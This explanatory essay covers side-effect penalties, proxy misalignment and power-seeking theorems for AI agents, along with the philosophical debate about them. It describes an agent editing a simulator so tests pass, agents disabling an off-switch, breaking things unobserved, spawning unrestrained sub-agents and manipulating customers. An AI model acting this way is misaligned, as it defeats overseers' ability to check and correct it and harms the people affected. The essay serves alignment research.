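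The same test is easier when an agent keeps its summary in writing. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) learns programs that turn the text an agent receives into named fields. In a household task, these include the agent's location, the places it has searched and what it is carrying. Hiding one group of fields at a time significantly lowered the agent's success rate for seven of the eight groups, by up to 36.1 percentage points. Some of that drop could have occurred because the incomplete record confused the agent. Replacing a field's value with a different but plausible one would avoid this problem and show whether the agent's action changes as the new value requires.

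## Predicting what the agent does to details it does not value

A summary that passes the earlier tests is good enough for the agent, but it may leave out details that people care about. An agent that is indifferent to a detail will change it whenever doing so makes its goal even slightly easier to reach.

### The cheapest way to reach a summary

Suppose an agent can bring about any of several low-level states, and write cost(x) for what it gives up to bring about x. The cost of reaching a summary y is then

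c(y) = min cost(x), over all states x with f(x) = y.

If the agent's reward is g(y), it picks the y with the highest g(y) − c(y), then a state in that block with the lowest cost. Its goal therefore affects which block it picks, but not which state it picks within the block.

Economists know this two-step choice from the theory of consumer spending. They call a person's utility weakly separable if a group of goods, x, affects it only through some function f(x):

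U(x, z) = W(f(x), z), where z is everything else the person consumes.

A small change in costs can reverse a detail the agent does not value while barely affecting the summary. For example, a household may value gas and electric heating only for their warmth. It can first work out the cheapest way to produce each amount of warmth, then decide how much to buy. If a unit of heat costs 10 cents from gas and 11 from electricity, the household uses only gas. If gas then rises to 12 cents, the household switches entirely to electricity, but the house stays almost as warm.

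The two steps can be separated only if the cost of x doesn't depend on z. For example, the cheapest way to heat the house may depend on how the household cooks, because a household that cooks with gas already pays for a gas connection.

### The vase in the way

For an agent that discounts the future, time is a cost too. In an example from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, an agent has to get from A to B as quickly as possible, and a vase stands in the shortest path. Suppose the goal is worth 10 on arrival and γ = 0.9. The route through the vase takes 2 steps and the route around it takes 3, so their values are

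through the vase: 0.9² · 10 = 8.10

around the vase: 0.9³ · 10 = 7.29.

An agent whose summary omits the vase takes the route through the vase and breaks it. Making the agent more patient doesn't prevent this. With γ = 0.999, the route through the vase is worth 9.980 and the other route 9.970, so the agent still breaks the vase to gain 0.01.

If the routes were equally long, the agent's goal would not determine which one it took. The choice might depend on which action its program lists first, or on habits left over from training. The agent might walk around the vase for a year, then break it when someone leaves a chair in the other route.

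The summary meets the standards of the earlier sections. Partition refinement merges the "vase intact" and "vase broken" states because the vase affects neither the reward nor the agent's movements. If broken glass slowed the agent by two steps, the route through the vase would be worth only 6.56, refinement would keep the vase in the summary, and the agent would go around the vase. Switching the agent off whenever it breaks something would also make the vase instrumentally relevant, although the agent might then prefer to break it where nobody can see.

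*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) quotes a warning from Dario Amodei and colleagues that an agent with a narrow objective might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand".

### When the goal omits something people value

A vase can break only once, so the loss is limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give conditions under which the loss has no limit. In their model:

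- People's utility U depends on L attributes of the world, and they always prefer more of each.
- A resource constraint limits the attributes. Raising any attribute uses resources, and lowering it frees them.
- The robot maximises a proxy, a stand-in for people's utility that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of them.
- The robot changes the world gradually and eventually gets the proxy as high as it can go.

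If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits must be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower one further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

That may not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. The main theorem therefore also assumes that, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Under this assumption, for any u, however low, the robot eventually drives people's utility to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

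The proof uses the set of feasible states with utility of at least u. Because this set is closed and bounded, one of its states has the highest proxy score in the set. From that state, the robot can score higher by lowering an omitted attribute and raising one that the proxy includes. The states with the best scores therefore lie outside the set, where utility is below u.

For a concrete case, suppose people value a delivery service's speed, a, and its safety, b, with a + b ≤ 0 and

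U = 2 − e⁻ᵃ − e⁻ᵇ.

Utility is 0 when speed and safety are both 0 (a = b = 0). If the robot maximises speed alone, it trades away safety without limit. Utility falls to about −1.1 when safety reaches −1, −146 at −5 and −22,000 at −10, because each further loss of safety hurts more and each gain in speed helps less. If people's utility were simply a + b, each trade would leave them exactly as well off as before. The theorem doesn't cover that case, because the set of equally good states is unbounded.

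Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a recommendation system. People value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only the first two. Suppose these start at 2 and the others at 6, for a total of 16. The total can rise to 20 as all four approach 5, but it ends at about 14.1, with revenue and quality at 7.07 and the others at 0. The loss is small because pushing an attribute below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. So the example doesn't fully meet the theorem's assumptions, although it does show utility rising and then falling.

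They consider two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that a suitable proxy rises only when people's utility does. The second is for people to keep updating the proxy. This fails if the robot wastes resources arbitrarily, since people would have to switch it off at once. If the robot never wastes anything, people can give it a proxy based on the attributes they currently care about most, relative to the resources each requires, and replace the proxy before that ranking changes. The robot must act slowly enough for them to keep up, and it must not interfere with the updates. Combining the two remedies leads to the best feasible state.

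### How much people would have to specify

Another response is to give the agent a better proxy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate a minimum for how much information about people's preferences a safe proxy must contain. One of their theorems describes people who care only about a summary. Outcomes in the same block are equally good, and the value of one block reveals nothing about another. The minimum, in bits, is

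(1/p) · [ v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q)) ].

Here v is the lowest acceptable value, and q is slightly above the value people get when an agent maximises a goal unrelated to theirs. Each block has an average, over the environments a capable agent might face, of the agent's best chance of reaching it, and p is the highest of these averages. A low p increases the information needed, because the agent probably can't reach any one outcome it knows is safe and so needs backup plans.

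With v = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files. Marklund and colleagues get much larger amounts by supposing that a single outcome might take terabytes to describe and that a plan might need millions or billions of them. But the expression in brackets depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. If one outcome in a hundred were safe, it would take only about 7 bits to pick out a safe one. If a capable agent can nearly always reach some broad block, such as "the lights stay on", then p is close to 1 and the minimum is tiny. Under the theorem, the danger therefore depends on p and q, which nobody has measured.

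Marklund and colleagues give an example of failure that doesn't depend on these figures. A coding agent maintains the software for a power grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent choosing actions at random would be very unlikely to do this, and they stress that the danger comes from competence. They also prove that limiting how far an agent departs from a harmless default can make even a poor proxy useful. For any positive amount of information, some combination of proxy and limit does better than the default, as long as the default policies are not all equally good. The proof doesn't specify where to set the limit.

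### Penalties for side effects

A designer who can't list everything people value might instead penalise the agent for changing the world. Krakovna and colleagues describe such a penalty as having two parts, a baseline to compare the world with and a measure of how far the world has moved from it. At each step the agent receives

task reward − β · deviation from the baseline.

The weight β lets the agent make worthwhile changes. An agent cooking an omelette has to break eggs, and the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty. In the vase example, a penalty worth more than 0.81 at the start makes the agent take the long way round.

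Each simple baseline creates a different problem:

| Baseline | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | Take sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a diner eating it |
| The world if the agent had never acted | Rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward, then put it back to break |
| The world if the agent had done nothing on this step | Put a vase on the belt without penalty, because it breaks only later |

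In the sushi example, the agent can reach its goal equally fast with or without touching the sushi. An agent with no penalty leaves the sushi alone, and adding the penalty makes it interfere. To fix the last problem in the table, Krakovna and colleagues simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on, starting from both the actual state and the baseline, and compare the two futures.

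The measure of deviation can also go wrong. If the penalty depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, it is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages, over all states, how much harder each has become to reach. Suppose a room has many vases and the agent can't mend them. Breaking the first makes the half of all states in which it is intact unreachable. Breaking the second rules out half of the remainder, or a quarter of all states, and breaking the tenth rules out only about 0.1%. The penalty rises with the damage, but an agent that has broken nine vases has little reason to spare the tenth.

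Turner and colleagues use a measure called attainable utility preservation. The designer adds a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and penalises the agent for changing how well it could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|, summed over the auxiliary rewards.

The idea is that many goals share the same means. Breaking a factory's equipment, for example, hinders most plans for using the factory, including plans for any corrected goal the agent's designers might later give it. In small grid worlds, as few as five random rewards were enough.

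The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise an agent about to be switched off could disable the switch without penalty, because staying on lets it pursue more goals. But the one-step comparison still penalizes this action too little. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on, and γ = 0.996. Staying on for ever is worth 250 and being switched off is worth almost nothing. But if the agent can wait one step and still disable the switch, disabling it now increases the value by only 1. In the experiments, the version that used this comparison disabled the switch. Simulating several steps of inaction makes the penalty much larger.

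*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells change by simple rules. With a single random auxiliary reward, agents completed their tasks while avoiding many but not all side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes rewarding the agent for remaining able to carry out tasks it might receive later. When combined with a baseline, the reward gives the agent no reason to interfere with other events in a deterministic environment, but the designer has to supply the baseline.

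*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that such measures remain limited to fairly simple environments because they require the agent to observe the state. They also need a sensible description of the state. In the real world, every action rearranges the air molecules, so the agent can never return to exactly the same state. An auxiliary reward for intact vases works there only because someone chose a summary that includes vases.

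An agent may also avoid the penalty by building a second agent. If the first agent keeps its own abilities unchanged while the second pursues the goal without restraint, a penalty on the first agent's abilities may miss most of the effects. Stuart Armstrong concluded that attainable utility preservation gives agents an incentive to build such an agent, and that relative reachability may too, depending on the baseline.

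### Resources as a summary of later options

Wentworth extended his argument about distant things to an agent's own future. He suggested that what an agent can do much later depends mainly on its resources, and hardly at all on the details of what it does now. In the strategy game StarCraft, a player can eventually move units anywhere on the map, so their exact positions don't affect the player's long-term options. The player can also tear down buildings and rebuild them elsewhere, though this uses up some resources.

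On this view, resources are a summary f(X) that groups states with the same long-run options. Turner's measure of power fits this description. It is roughly the best value an agent can get from a state, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each of n final outcomes has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent can choose any of them. The best reward is n/(n + 1) on average, or 0.5 with one option, 0.67 with two and 0.91 with ten.

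This summary is only for the long run. A StarCraft player in a battle needs to know exactly where the units are, because losing the battle would reduce the player's resources. As in the tests for a sequence of decisions, details still matter if they affect how the summary changes.

Turner liked the analysis and drew a worrying consequence from it. He noted that most reward functions based on an agent's sensors give the same reward whether humans flourish or perish, as long as the agent has power in both futures. The agent then chooses whichever future takes fewer resources to bring about. That could still be the one in which humans survive. For example, an agent that relies on people to run its power stations has a reason to keep them alive, but only as long as using people takes the fewest resources.

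Rewarding the agent directly for keeping the means to its goal can also fail. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for an intermediate step can stop an agent from going further. Suppose finishing a job gives a reward of 100 and takes 1,000 steps, an average of 0.1 per step. An agent that maximises its average reward will never start the job if it also gets 0.2 for every step it spends holding its tools and can't work while holding them.

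Wentworth also suggested that resources could help define coherent choice. Theorems about coherence usually assume a resource, called money, that agents always want more of. An agent is incoherent if it spends money it didn't need to spend. For example, someone who pays a dollar to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for juice, and a third to swap juice for tea has tea again and three dollars less.

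But money isn't a basic feature of the universe, so in reply to Turner, Wentworth proposed using the few variables through which nearby things affect distant ones. An agent that gives up control over these variables and gets nothing in return does worse at almost any distant goal, so an observer could call this a waste without knowing what the agent wants. If there are several such variables, however, the observer still couldn't compare many choices. For example, the observer couldn't tell whether a trip that uses 5 litres of fuel and takes 2 hours is more wasteful than one that uses 3 litres and takes 4 hours without knowing how much the agent values fuel and time.

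### Rewards that depend only on features

Turner's original theorems used a counting argument. For any reward function, the argument considers every way of reassigning its values among the outcomes. If one choice leaves more outcomes open than another, it is the better choice under most of these reassignments. In an example adapted from his, an agent can go left to one of two rooms or right to one of three, and stays in the room it picks. If all five rewards differ, the best room is on the right in three-fifths of the reassignments.

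The argument doesn't carry over directly to realistic rewards, which depend on features such as dots eaten or touchdowns scored. Suppose the reward depends only on the shape in each room, and both rooms on the left contain a triangle, while the rooms on the right contain two circles and a star. Most reassignments give the two triangle rooms different rewards, which a reward based only on shape cannot do. The count therefore includes goals that the designer cannot specify.

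Turner solved this by reassigning the values of the features instead. There are three shapes, two of them on the right, so two-thirds of the reassignments favor going right. In this case, using features makes the tendency stronger. But if the reward depended only on whether the agent had gone left or right, there would be one feature on each side and no tendency either way.

The new argument requires that relabelling the features can turn everything available on one side into something available on the other. This sometimes fails, as when the features are an agent's coordinates on a map and the agent can finish at (−1, −1) on the left or (1, 1) on the right. If the two coordinates have weights u and v, the left is worth −(u + v) and the right is worth u + v. Swapping the weights changes neither value, so the theorem does not predict which way most agents go. That depends on whether designers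 tend to use positive or negative weights.

Turner made the same point about an agent trained to play StarCraft, whose reward is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If any weight is positive, the agent learns to gather that resource, which requires it to survive. If all the weights are negative, it learns to discard all its resources and has no incentive to avoid losing. Turner acknowledged that people could have worked this out without his theorems.

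Leaving something out of the reward can create a tendency to stay alive. Suppose an agent first chooses whether to live or die, then presses one of two buttons. The buttons lead to different observations if it is alive, but to the same observation if it is dead. If its goal can depend on which button it presses, living and dying each allow two histories, so neither choice is favored. If its goal can depend only on what it observes, there are three possible histories, and two of them require it to live. In Turner's summary, instrumental convergence is absent for goals about full histories of actions and observations, strong for goals about histories of observations, and moderate for goals about states.

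His later work showed that agents need not be perfect maximisers. Suppose an agent chooses among three outcomes worth 10, 5 and 0, and it has to stay alive to reach two of them. There are six ways to assign these values to the outcomes, and in four of them the best outcome requires staying alive. The worst outcome also requires staying alive in four of the six, so an agent that minimised utility would have the same bias towards survival. An agent that picked at random from the outcomes worth at least 3 would favour survival in two assignments and have no preference in the other four.

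In a warning he later added to this work, Turner calls it a mistake to treat a reward function as the goal of the agent it trains, because rewards during training only shape the agent's behaviour and need not become what it wants. The theorems concern agents that choose by the values they are given, which a trained network may not do.

### Whether the description of the state is subjective

Counting arguments seem to depend on how we divide the world into states. Suppose Pac-Man can either let a ghost catch him, which leads to a single "game over" state, or escape and reach several other states. If "game over" were instead a million different states, most reward functions over states would favor dying. One critic imagined adding to the state a blog that the agent writes and nobody reads. The agent could then never reach the same state by two different routes, and Turner's measure would give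 every state the same power.

Turner replied that the agent's design and the world together fix the description. The designer decides what the agent observes and which actions it can take, and the world determines what follows each action. Anyone who claims that "game over" is a million states is therefore making a claim about the agent's inputs that may be false. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, answered that the designer's decision is then the subjective part, since there can be several reasonable ways to encode the same problem. Turner agreed that no single encoding is correct, but said that once people have stated their beliefs about which agents will exist and which rewards they will have, they have nothing more to choose when making the prediction.

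Using features settles part of this dispute. If Pac-Man's reward depends only on the dots he has eaten, splitting "game over" into a million states adds no possible rewards and gives dying no advantage. The same is true of the unread blog if the reward ignores it. The count then depends on which features the reward can include, which a designer can look up.

The critic with the blog also described a sales chatbot that is rewarded when the customer pays. If every message it sends leads to a new state, all states have equal power and most reward functions over them don't favor manipulation. Yet this particular reward might favor manipulating the customer, or even taking over computers to secure the payments. Turner answered that instrumental convergence concerns most goals, not any particular one. That is a fair defense of the theorem, but it also means that finding no general tendency toward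 power doesn't show that a specific agent won't seek it. The critic thought simpler reward functions should count for more, since people are more likely to use them.

### The philosophical debate

Philosophers have begun to question how much these arguments show about real AI systems. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad challenges the theorems themselves. He notes that critics could instead deny that anyone has strong incentives to build such systems, or that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe.

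Counting reassignments is a weak basis for predicting what an agent will do. Two-thirds of the reassignments favor going right, but a given agent won't necessarily go right with probability two-thirds, because nobody chooses an agent's goal by shuffling values at random. Designers may pick goals that favor the smaller set of options, such as finishing a task and shutting down.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow asked what a rational agent would do if its desires were random. He found biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its desires and having more choices later, but not towards other commonly cited instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that these biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligent AI is likely to cause a catastrophe.

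Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025) dispute the claim that rational agents will try to keep their goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. This may be right about what rationality requires, but it has less force for an agent that plans with a fixed reward function, because such an agent compares whole futures before it acts. Suppose the robot from the earlier sections is Away with a charged battery, and has an extra button that would make it want to stay Away for ever. By its current reward, pressing that button is worth 0 and pressing Go is worth 8.90, so it presses Go.

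In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney partly defends the claim that power is useful for many goals. He doubts that the claim always helps to predict what an agent will do, because observers can't always rank options by power without knowing the agent's goals. For example, a workshop and a boat are useful for different things. Blackwell's theorem similarly leaves many sources of information unranked. Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that controlled everything, including the workshop and the boat, could do whatever either one allows.
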